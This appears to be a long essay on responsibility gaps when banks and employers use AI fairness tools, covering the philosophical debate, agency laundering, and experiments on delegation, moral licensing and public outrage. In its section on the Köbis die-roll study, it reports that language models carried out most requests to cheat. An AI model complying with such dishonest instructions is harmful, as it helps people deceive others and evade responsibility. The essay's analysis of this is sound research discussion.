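Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that all four problems should share one name. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and the larger amount we strongly intuit that someone should bear. Solving one of the other problems can leave this mismatch in place. For example, if the welfare agency publishes its reasons, a family it wrongly accused may understand what happened and still have nobody to blame. This is a good reason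 to treat the four problems separately, and an organisation that buys software to explain its model should ask which of them the explanations would solve.

### Is the gap real, and does it matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that we hold people responsible not only by blaming them but also by asking for their reasons and judging what their actions show about them, and that we adapt these practices to new situations. A rejected borrower who finds nobody to blame can still ask the bank to justify its choice of tool. The best reply is that one kind of responsibility can't always replace another. As Da Silva notes, an explanation doesn't obviously help a person who needs redress. Someone who lost a house because the bank wrongly refused her a mortgage might understand exactly why it refused and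 still have reason to want more than an explanation.

Peter Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage". According to Da Silva's *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Königs argues that a real gap exists only if nobody is responsible for a harm and the system's autonomy is the reason. Harm caused by carelessness or malice doesn't count, which he thinks excludes most of the supposed examples. Fairness tools seem to support his view, since somebody has usually skipped a check or chosen a setting.

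Da Silva replies that small changes to the examples can bring back the responsibility gap. For example, several people might build parts of a medical AI in a garage, each falling slightly short of what they should do. Their individual failings might not add up to responsibility for all the harm, and they might be too loosely organised to be responsible for the rest as a group. Groups like this make much open-source software, including some software that banks could use to correct their models. Königs may well be right that gaps are rare, but he hasn't shown that an organisation will never face one.

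Others accept that gaps exist but don't find them troubling. *Four Responsibility Gaps* discusses Simpson and Müller's argument that a bridge can collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk to each person as low as technology allows. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also concludes that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions with AI are, so the comparison assumes what it needs to prove. This is especially true of fairness tools, because experts still disagree about which groups to test and how large a difference to allow.

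Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether the responsibility gap exists. They call the debate "old wine in new bottles" because it depends on an older disagreement about what makes someone responsible. On one view, we can rightly blame people only if they are already responsible, and whether they are depends on capacities such as control and knowledge. On the other view, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, our practices of holding each other responsible determine who is responsible. Of the seven authors they examine, the two who believe the gap exists both take the first view.

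This helps to explain why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments, but the bank still has to decide what to do about its loan officer. Blaming her for gaps she couldn't see would be unfair even if everyone got used to it. Oimann and Tollon note that followers of Strawson usually handle such cases by requiring blame to be fitting. But it is hard to decide whether blame fits the officer without asking what she knew and what she could change, so in practice both sides have to ask much the same questions.

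### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. Kiener holds a person morally answerable for a harm, even if she did nothing wrong, if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The example is a lorry driver, imagined by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

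Many people contribute to an unfair rejection in this way, including engineers, testers, managers and the loan officer. All of them had some duty to guard against it, so each is answerable, even though others are too. Kiener sees a dilemma here, because a rejected applicant can't realistically question 40 people, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The second half of this dilemma seems easier to resolve. Kiener allows that people with more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. It then wouldn't be arbitrary for the bank's applicants to start with the manager who chose the fairness measure. Kiener also argues that people who volunteer to take responsibility permit others to hold them answerable, so a bank could appoint a willing manager to answer for the tool before anything goes wrong.

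Critics can object that answering for harm isn't the same as deserving blame, so the culpability gap remains. Kiener asks why anyone would still need blame once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, and adds that blame remains appropriate if their answers reveal a fault. One explanation, from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, is that people have less reason to prevent harm if they can always escape blame. But careless people can't escape it under Kiener's proposal, and blaming those who took every reasonable care would add little incentive to prevent harm. The victim may still need compensation, which the bank can pay even if none of its staff deserves blame.

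### Misplaced blame and hidden responsibility

People also blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the rest of the system. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) quotes Karen Yeung's description of such people as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". The loan officer would be a moral crumple zone if the bank disciplined her for a gap that its own cut-offs had produced.

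Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe how someone can hide a responsibility that she really has. Imagine that the bank's lending director prefers the more profitable correction, which raises group A's cut-off, but doesn't want to defend it. She sets the software to maximise profit, knowing what it will do, and tells the board that an objective tool found the best solution. This meets all five conditions for agency laundering:

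1. She is morally responsible for how the bank corrects the gap.
2. She makes sure that the software plays a causal part in the correction.
3. She attributes a morally relevant quality to the software, in this case objectivity.
4. This obscures how far she herself caused the result.
5. She therefore fails to account adequately for something for which she is responsible.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine a head of department who wants to abolish a subject and refers the question to a committee that is sure to agree. If the head uses the committee to hide the plan, the head launders agency. If the head sincerely believes that departments should make such decisions democratically, setting up the committee is the only action that needs explaining, even if the vote is just as predictable.

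Schools in Houston used a system called EVAAS, which scored teachers by their pupils' test results, to decide whom to dismiss. The district defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But a pupil's progress isn't the same as the teacher's contribution to it, so teachers got a misleading account of why they had lost their jobs. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering. They contrast it with the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge in Wisconsin had seen a COMPAS risk score. The state's supreme court allowed this because the judge had also given independent reasons, and it said that judges may not rely on the score alone. Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge may have found those reasons after seeing the score, so a rule requiring reasons can't guarantee that they are the real ones.

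These problems call for different responses. If there is a real responsibility gap, looking harder for a culprit won't help. In a crumple zone, people should stop blaming the operator and ask who designed her job. With laundering, they should demand an account from the person who is hiding. The problems can overlap, because a company may launder its own agency by claiming a responsibility gap, for example by saying that its model was too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the harm. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that, to close the gap, society has to confront big technology firms and wealthy people who can get away with breaking rules. That sounds more like a complaint about people who escape their responsibility than the original argument that nobody has any.

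### Three test cases

Oimann and Tollon observe that philosophers have mostly discussed responsibility gaps in general terms, using autonomous weapons and self-driving cars as examples. Specific cases involving fairness tools make it easier to tell whether automation removed responsibility, moved it or only obscured it.

**A deployer ignores known limits.** The software company warns that it hasn't tested its tool on people with short credit histories and recommends that staff assess these applicants by hand. The lending director reads the warning but uses the tool for everyone to save money. The tool rejects many recent immigrants who would have repaid.

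The director had knowledge and control, so she deserves blame, and automation did not reduce her responsibility. If she tells the applicants that the algorithm decided, she obscures her responsibility. The case is harder if only the data team read the warning and nobody told her. But her role includes anticipating what could go wrong with the bank's lending, so she may be to blame for never asking. The company also deserves some blame if it put the warning where few customers would find it.

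**A certified tool fails for an untested combination.** Eva Schmidt describes a case like this in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* An employer uses a fully automated hiring system. The developers tested it for discrimination and found none, and a trusted independent body certified it as free of bias. But it still discriminates against people with a particular combination of race and gender. These invented figures show how that can happen:

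| | Qualified applicants | Invited to interview | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 600 | 270 | 45% |
| White women | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Black men | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The system invites exactly 50% of qualified white applicants and 50% of qualified Black applicants. It also invites 50% of the men and 50% of the women. Anyone who tests race and gender separately will find equal opportunity, even though four in five qualified Black women don't get an interview.

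Schmidt thinks it would be hard to hold either the developers or the employer responsible, even indirectly, so the gap remains. That seems too generous to the testers, given these figures. They already had the data and needed only one more table, and it is well known that a model might fail for a combination of groups. Much of the responsibility has moved from recruiters to the people who chose the tests and the body that certified the result. The employer has a better excuse, provided it had no reason to doubt the certificate.

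But nobody can test every combination. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so these 1,200 applicants would average little more than one each. If the system fails for a rare combination, perhaps nobody was negligent. Da Silva reports Himmelreich's definition, under which a responsibility gap exists if nobody is responsible for something a machine did, but a person who had done the same thing would have been. A recruiter who rejected these applicants out of prejudice would deserve blame, so automation may have removed some responsibility.

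The employer can still act. Da Silva suggests that someone who isn't fully responsible can fill a gap in responsibility by serving its purposes, for example by apologising or paying compensation. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel to argue that people also share a responsibility to uncover such problems and make sure someone is assigned to solve them. Once the employer learns of the failure, it can no longer plead ignorance. If it keeps using the system unchanged, it is in the same position as the lending director.

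A welfare agency's software recommends which claims to refuse, and a caseworker has to approve each refusal. Her target is 360 claims an hour, or ten seconds per claim. She has the authority to reject any recommendation, but she doesn't have time to read the evidence.

Buddeberg holds that a human reviewer needs enough freedom from time pressure to examine each decision properly. A caseworker who has ten seconds for each decision can't do that, however well she understands the software. Schmidt hopes that explanations would let reviewers recognise discrimination and so take responsibility for their decisions, but this caseworker wouldn't have time to read an explanation that takes a minute.

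Whoever set the target now bears most of the responsibility that the caseworker once had for these decisions, though her signature obscures this. If the public blames her for the unfair refusals, she is a moral crumple zone. If the agency's director defends the refusals by saying that a trained professional reviewed each one, that is agency laundering through a person instead of software, which Rubel and colleagues expressly allow for. She may still deserve blame for missing a mistake that anyone could spot in ten seconds. On Kiener's view, she also owes refused claimants an answer. If she truthfully told them that she had ten seconds, they would know to question whoever set the target.

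### Is there a duty to use the fairer machine?

If software decides more fairly than people do, it may be wrong to leave the decisions to people. Suppose loan officers approve 60% of the good borrowers in group B, while the software would approve 80% and treat group A just as well. For every 500 good borrowers in group B, 100 lose a loan because the bank prefers human judgement, and they have a serious complaint.

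Susienka considers whether people might have a responsibility to hand such decisions over to software, but argues that doing so would sacrifice respect for people's dignity in high-stakes cases such as criminal sentences and life-saving treatment. That respect requires a decision-maker who understands what the decision means for the person's life and takes it on as their own, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. Software can't do this even if it always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. People who hand over these decisions may also lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. Susienka therefore defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

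Susienka objects that statistical predictions treat people as members of a kind instead of as individuals. Prejudice does this too, so a prejudiced judge doesn't give a defendant much recognition either. A defendant might also give up the judge's personal attention for a fairer sentence. And a right to a human decision is of little use if the person has only ten seconds to decide. Susienka partly shares this last worry and doubts that people who supervise AI would often override it.

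The case for handing decisions to software is stronger in consumer lending, where the officer may never meet the applicant, than in a criminal court. But the bank's duty is to treat applicants fairly, and it does not have to remove people to do that. In Allegheny County, workers who used the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone. A bank should therefore compare its officers, the software and the two together before it concludes that fairness requires full automation. It also has to defend the measure of fairness it uses in that comparison.

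The duty is weaker if nobody can give reasons for the software's decisions. For Buddeberg, being responsible includes justifying our actions to the people they affect. If nobody understands how a system reached its result, a reviewer can at best explain why the organisation uses the system. The person affected then can't check whether the facts were right or learn what to change. Teachers in Houston had this problem because each score depended on so many others that the district would have had to recalculate all of them to check one.

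People's reasons can be unreliable too, and some are excuses they think of afterwards. But even an insincere reason gives the applicant something to check. If an officer says an applicant's income was too low, a payslip can prove the officer wrong. A bank that hands its decisions to fairer software should be able to offer at least as much, by telling applicants which facts the software used and why the bank set the cut-off where it did. Otherwise an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may have no way to show the mistake.

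## Whether operators feel and act less responsible when a tool handles fairness

A loan officer can be responsible for a decision and still feel that it wasn't hers. If a fairness tool makes her feel this way, she might check files less carefully or care less about fairness in the decisions the bank still leaves to her. But feelings and conduct don't have to change together. She could feel guilty about every rejection and still sign 100 a day without reading the files, to meet her target.

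People's statements about responsibility can also differ from how they act on it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision-makers who had received advice, and could spend points to punish them. Participants rated people who followed a human adviser as less responsible than people who followed an AI, but did not punish them any less. A bank that wants to know how a tool has affected its officers should look at their work as well as ask how responsible they feel.

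### Handing a moral choice to a machine

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 5,639 people to choose between two real charities. One option gave $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child, and the other gave $7 for vitamin A for seven children. Before choosing, half the participants could hand the decision to another participant, and the other half could hand it to an AI. Those who handed it over never learned the result. In the versions with real consequences, the researchers carried out about one decision in ten.

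| Share who handed over the decision | To a person | To an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donations | 7% | 17% |
| General public, hypothetical donations | 21% | 26% |
| General public, real donations | 16% | 30% |

When the donations were real, people became less willing to delegate to a person and more willing to delegate to an AI. Hüholt and Szech think the AI offered a better excuse. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated AI as more capable of moral decisions when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Those who could only delegate to a person rated AI the same either way. This suggests that people persuaded themselves to trust the AI when they had a reason to, though the change was small.

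The participants' own explanations fit this account less well. Among the students who delegated to an AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision, and only 19% wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% mentioned handing over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech interpret the claim that the AI would decide better as self-justification, but some participants may have believed it.

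People who delegated also felt less responsible. Their ratings, which combined how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and their sense of moral duty, were about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those of people who decided for themselves. The difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. But people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate, as Hüholt and Szech acknowledge. Comparing everyone who had the AI option with everyone who had the human option is safer, because the options were assigned at random. The average ratings of these two groups were within a few hundredths of a point of each other, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. The AI option led more people to delegate, but it doesn't seem to have made people feel less responsible overall.

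Delegating might also protect people from punishment. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether to have their own answers or a delegate's determine another participant's pay. The delegate was either a person or an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people did. Participants also stated how much, up to €4, they would add to or take from the pay of the person whose choice affected them.

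On average they gave something even after a failure. Someone who had relied on their own answers and failed got €0.85, while someone who had delegated to the algorithm and failed got €1.30, a statistically significant difference. When the delegate was a person, the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, and the difference was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment, but they don't report a test of whether the algorithm's advantage was larger than the human delegate's. Their averages and p-values imply that such a test would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the contrast could easily be due to chance. Participants also did not delegate significantly more often to the algorithm (56% of the time) than to a person (46%). They mostly delegated when they thought they had solved the puzzles badly.

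Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, looked at conduct instead. Their participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it:

| How the participant reported | Share who were fully honest |
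|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose an example dataset to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, had nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues explain that vague instructions let people cheat without spelling out what they want. The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a random choice would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the totals participants reported, so they don't depend on this way of counting.

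The dial is much like the bank's choice of what its correction software should maximise. A manager who would never write "reject 140 good borrowers from group A" might still set the software to maximise profit, which led to those rejections. The loan officer doesn't control this setting, so the experiment is better evidence about the people who configure a tool than about those who use its recommendations.

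In the experiments, people also didn't always behave worse when they delegated to machines than when they delegated to other people. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked human agents. In a version about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare slightly less, 82.9% of their income compared with 85.0% for human agents. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, and the language models roughly 60% to 95%. In another experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating made people more cooperative.

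### From games to lending

A die roll has one honest answer, and the person who lies about it keeps the money. Fairness is rarely so clear, because two careful people at the bank could disagree about which measure to use. The bank also gets most of the profit from an unfair rejection, and the officer gains only if her pay or her job depends on it. The charity experiment is more like a fairness decision because it has no obviously right answer and affects other people. But the participants handed over the whole decision and never saw the result, whereas a loan officer sees the recommendation and has to sign it.

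In *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022), 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany tended to delegate dismissals to an algorithm more than they did promotions. This fits a wish to avoid blame, though people may also delegate dismissals just because they find them unpleasant.

The experiment closest to a fairness decision is in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000 and an AI that predicted who would default. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants overrode its profit-maximising recommendation more often. But many avoided the explanations: about 80% chose to see the predictions and only about 45% the explanations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. In a version of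 the experiment that drew attention to fairness audits, people whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than people with neutral pay. This difference almost disappeared when the explanations contained no demographic information.

This is good evidence that operators sometimes check less because they don't want to know. But the experiment can't show that using software made anyone less careful, because Chan varied how people were paid and what the explanations contained, and did not compare advice from an AI with the same advice from a person. Some participants may also have skipped explanations without any moral motive. In a second experiment with no fairness question, people offered about a quarter less for an explanation after learning a fact that made it more useful.

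### Does a fair tool license unfairness?

Moral licensing is the idea that doing something good frees people to do something worse afterwards. In a 2001 experiment, Monin and Miller let some participants reject blatantly sexist statements. These participants were then more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited a man better. They seemed to worry less about looking sexist after showing that they weren't.

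At a bank, licensing could affect decisions the tool doesn't control. Suppose the tool equalises approval rates for good borrowers across groups, but officers still set interest rates. An officer who thinks the bank has dealt with fairness might offer borrowers in group B worse terms without much thought. A test of approval rates alone would not detect this.

People often cite Emilio Castilla's 2008 study of a large service organisation as a workplace example. ACM-W Europe's *The Moral Credential Effect* summarises it as showing that a merit-based reward system increased gender and racial disparities in staff rewards, and suggests that managers who trusted the system became more biased. If managers still decide how a performance rating translates into money, equal ratings don't guarantee equal rewards. But a study of one organisation's records can't easily show what its managers were thinking.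 They might have been just as biased without the system, or the system might have given them more opportunity to act on their bias. The study is therefore a good reason to check the decisions around a formal system, but weak evidence for licensing.

Experiments have produced mixed results. ACM-W Europe cites an analysis of 91 studies with more than 7,000 participants that found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Giurge, Lin and Effron, in *Moral Credentials and the 2020 Democratic Presidential Primary*, think that figure is probably inflated because journals are more likely to publish positive results. A large study across several laboratories replicated Monin and Miller's result, but the effect was only 0.14 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen person with such credentials would show a stronger preference for a man than a randomly chosen person without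 them about 54% of the time. Several licensing experiments on subjects other than discrimination have failed to replicate.

Giurge and colleagues then ran two of the largest tests so far, with 4,371 American Democrats in total. In the first, some participants could endorse a woman for president over Donald Trump, some could endorse a man over Trump and some endorsed nobody. They then rated whether a sales job in the cement industry suited one gender better, from −3 (much better for women) to 3 (much better for men). The average rating was 0.26 after endorsing a woman, 0.25 after endorsing a man and 0.34 with no endorsement. If licensing had occurred, the average should have been highest after endorsing a woman. The second experiment, with different opponents, showed no licensing either.

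No published experiment seems to have tested moral licensing with a fairness tool. *AI as moral cover* (2025) argues that AI can let people discriminate while still believing they are objective, but the argument is theoretical. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, professionals relied on a fair system as much as on a discriminatory one, but this doesn't show whether the fair system made them feel they had proved their own fairness.

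In the classic experiments, people earned moral credentials by doing something themselves. A loan officer usually just receives the fairness tool, so it isn't obvious that using it would make her feel she has done her part. The manager who fought for the budget to buy it seems more likely to feel that way. The officer could still become less watchful because she believes the problem has gone. ACM-W Europe describes research by Kaiser and colleagues in which the mere presence of diversity programmes made people less likely to recognise discrimination. Someone who trusts a fairness tool in this way might miss an unfair rejection without wanting to discriminate.

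### People who blamed themselves more

Other experiments point in the opposite direction. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a bank employee who was paired with either a colleague or an AI system to assess loan applications. In the scenario, an internal investigation found the team responsible for a mistake, and the description gave no reason to blame one member more than the other.

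Participants divided responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the employee bore all of it. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else.

| Mistake | Employee is | Colleague as partner | AI as partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Oneself | 41 | 48 | 7 |
| Falsified finances (study 2) | Someone else | 51 | 65 | 13 or 14 |
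| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 54 | 65 | 11 |
| Loans people couldn't afford (study 3) | Oneself | 48 | 59 | 10 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Oneself | 45 | 56 | 10 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else | 55 | 64 | 9 |

(The text and the summary table of the paper give slightly different averages for the falsified finances.)

In every comparison, people assigned the employee more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. In study 4, people were more lenient towards themselves than towards someone else, but an AI partner increased the employee's share by about the same amount in both cases. It also made little difference whether the mistake ruined somebody's finances or just created extra work for another team.

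Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as having little autonomy. It works within limits that others have set, so the employee seems to be the one who could have chosen differently. In study 2, participants rated the employee as more autonomous relative to an AI than relative to a colleague. These ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that the AI added to the employee's share of responsibility. Two other explanations had less support. People with an AI partner did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth, and although they thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

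The explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. Participants rated autonomy immediately after dividing the responsibility, so they may have made the two answers agree. A better test would vary the AI's autonomy, for example by telling some participants that it could approve loans by itself.

In study 1, people with an AI partner took 48% of the responsibility on average, but their answers varied much more than those of people with a human colleague. The spread was so wide that many must have taken nearly all the responsibility or hardly any. Some of a bank's loan officers might therefore blame themselves for everything the software does, while others blame the software.

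Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly fix their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The results were consistent, though, so the whole effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The bigger problem is that participants made no real decisions. They imagined working at a bank, learned of a mistake and moved a slider, without risking a job or having to face an applicant. None of the scenarios mentioned a fairness tool.

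Two sets of experiments with managers had similar results, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business, where the researchers work. The university's *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?* describes how more than 400 managers considered whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. They took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm recommended it than when the human resources department did. The university's *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability* reports that marketing managers who worked directly with AI felt more responsible and were less willing to make ethically questionable decisions. This suggests that feeling responsible can affect conduct, or at least what managers say they would do.

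This also seems to happen outside the laboratory. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which found that employees rarely pass on an AI's output unchanged. Employees who have to defend a decision to a customer have good reason to rework the AI's output, but their changes may not improve it.

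### How both sets of findings could hold

Hüholt and Szech's participants decided whether to take on a difficult choice, while those of Nyilasy and colleagues divided the blame after a mistake. The same manager might let software choose between two cut-offs to avoid making the choice herself, and then accept most of the blame when an audit finds discrimination.

The slider also measures only how participants divide responsibility, not how much of it they feel. Suppose an officer and her colleague make a mistake together, and she rates each of them 5 out of 10 for responsibility. Her share is 50%. After a similar mistake with software, she gives herself 4 and the software 3. Her share rises to 57%, although she feels less responsible than before. Nyilasy and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a tool that makes every human operator feel somewhat less responsible.

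How operators act can differ from how responsible they feel. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) discusses staff who must answer for decisions made with software they did not choose. In research it cites, some employees avoided the software as much as they could, while others who had little say accepted its results without question. An officer with little say might feel fully responsible and still check nothing, because she doesn't expect checking to make a difference.

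### A test with real operators

A bank could settle much of this by running an experiment with its own loan officers. It would divide them at random into three groups and give every group the same prepared files with the same recommendations, some of them unfair. It would tell one group that the recommendations came from a credit analyst, another that they came from ordinary software, and the third that they came from software corrected for fairness. To keep these descriptions truthful, the bank could use only files on which the analyst and both versions of the software had made the same recommendation.

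The bank would then record several things for each officer:

- how responsible she feels, with separate ratings for herself, the source of the recommendation and the bank
- how long she spends on each file and which documents she opens
- how many of the unfair recommendations she catches
- whether she offers similar borrowers in groups A and B the same interest rate

If officers who believed the software was corrected caught fewer unfair recommendations but felt just as responsible, they would probably be trusting it too much. If they also felt less responsible, they might be using the label as an excuse. If they caught just as many but gave group B worse interest rates, that would look like licensing. To test licensing properly, the bank would also have to let some managers choose the tool and assign it to others, since only those who chose it could count it as their own good deed.

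To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, the bank would need about 390 unfair files in each group if every result were independent. Results from the same officer tend to be alike, so the bank might need twice as many, or about 40 officers per group with 20 unfair files each. A small lender couldn't do this alone, but several lenders that use the same software could run the experiment together.

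## How other people divide credit and blame

Customers, jurors and journalists will form their own view of who is to blame, however responsible a loan officer feels, and their reactions can influence what a bank does next. If people are less angry about discrimination when it comes from software, the bank has less to fear from it. The bank also has less to gain from a correction if people give less praise for fairness that comes from software. Researchers have tested whether people react in these ways, mostly by having them read a short story about an organisation and rate those involved.

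### Anger at discrimination by software

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies of hiring. In a typical story, a technology company hires almost no women because whoever screens the applications rates women lower than men. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was a self-learning algorithm. Participants' ratings run from 0 to 100 unless the table gives another scale.

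| Study | What participants rated | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How prejudiced the screener was | 54 | 72 |
| 2 | Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| 3 | Outrage at the company | 65 | 60 |
| 4 | Criticism of a company that hired few women | 54 | 60 |
| 4 | Praise for a company that hired many women | 42 | 51 |
| 5 | Outrage among Norwegian technology workers (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 6.60 |
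| 6 | Outrage at the discrimination (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.85 |
| 8 | Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in study 3. In studies 2 and 6, the difference became significant only after the researchers recruited more participants, a practice that can produce false positives. But they found the same pattern in five further experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect in those experiments ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations and was smallest in the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. With an effect of that size, a random person who read about the human screener would be more outraged than a random person who read about the algorithm about 57% of the time. The effect in this sample was also weaker among women, the group the discrimination harmed.

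Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged because they don't believe software can want to keep women out. In study 2, the whole difference in outrage was statistically accounted for by differences in how prejudiced the screener seemed. Study 6 tested this more directly by describing the company that had written the software. When its male managers had a reputation for treating women badly, outrage rose to 5.83, almost the same as for a human screener. When women ran the company and it paid men and women equally, outrage fell to 4.96, although the software discriminated in the same way.

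Study 7 fits this explanation less well. Describing the algorithm as humanlike made it seem more prejudiced (60 instead of 46), but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more forgiving towards humanlike machines, which would cancel out the effect. That may be right, but they had predicted that outrage would rise.

The exception in study 3 matters most to a company worried about its reputation. Participants rated their outrage at the company before and after they learned about the discrimination. Those who read about the algorithm started out angrier than those who read about the specialist (24 points against 11), apparently because they disliked the idea of software screening applicants. Learning about the discrimination raised their outrage by 41 points, compared with 49 for the specialist group, so the company with the algorithm ended up no better off.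 Asking people twice may have influenced their second answer, but the result is a good reason not to assume that software protects a company from public anger.

The result on legal liability is also limited. All the participants in study 8 were men, and they read that rejected women were suing the company for intentional discrimination and had to show intentional prejudice. Participants were therefore again judging largely motive, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a disparate-impact claim, which doesn't depend on motive.

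### Praise for fairer results

Each of the 211 participants in study 4 compared two companies, one with an algorithm and one with a human specialist. Participants criticised the company with the algorithm less in the version where both companies were among the worst 5% in their industry for hiring women, and praised it less in the version where both were among the best 5%. The reduction was larger for praise (9 points) than for criticism (5 points), but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

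Bigman and colleagues describe the second version as equality, but the algorithm in the story consistently rated women higher than men, which is a preference for women and not the correction of a bias against them. A bank that raises the approval rate of good borrowers in group B from 60% to 80%, to match group A, is only closing a gap. Participants criticised the successful company more when it used the algorithm (28) than when it used the specialist (20), which the researchers had not expected. Some may have disliked software that favours one sex, and an algorithm that only closed a gap might have earned more praise.

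Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, studied a choice closer to the bank's. They ran three experiments in the United Kingdom with 484 participants in total. In each, a company chose between software that was accurate but favoured men and software that was less accurate but gave men and women equal chances. Participants knew both options and which one the company had picked. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much condemnation (such as anger or disgust) and how much admiration or gratitude they felt.

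In the hiring experiment, choosing the fair software raised participants' average positive feelings from 1.73 to 2.32 and lowered their condemnation from 2.58 to 1.74. The results for dismissals were similar. People with stronger feelings were more willing to speak well or badly of the company. But all these averages were below 3, so a typical participant was not very moved by either choice.

The third experiment specified how accurate the software was. Everyone the company hired using the biased software had the right skills, compared with either 90% or 60% of those it hired using the fair software.

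| | Biased software chosen | Fair software chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings, fair software 90% accurate | 1.74 | 2.73 |
| Positive feelings, fair software 60% accurate | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| Condemnation, fair software 90% accurate | 2.27 | 1.43 |
| Condemnation, fair software 60% accurate | 2.33 | 1.75 |

At 60% accuracy, the gain in positive feelings was no longer statistically significant. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues conclude that people may admire fairness only if accuracy does not fall below some acceptable level. This is plausible, but the two gains (0.99 and 0.40) are not clearly different, since a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference. In both cases, people clearly condemned companies that chose the biased software.

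Accuracy in this experiment means the share of people hired who have the right skills. The equivalent for the bank is the share of approved applicants who repay. In the earlier example, lowering group B's cut-off reduces that share from 89% to 86%, a much smaller loss than the ones in the experiment. Raising group A's cut-off instead increases it to 90%. The bank could then announce that it had achieved equal opportunity and become more accurate, without mentioning the 140 good borrowers it now turns away. The public might well admire this correction more than lowering group B's cut-off, even though it is worse.

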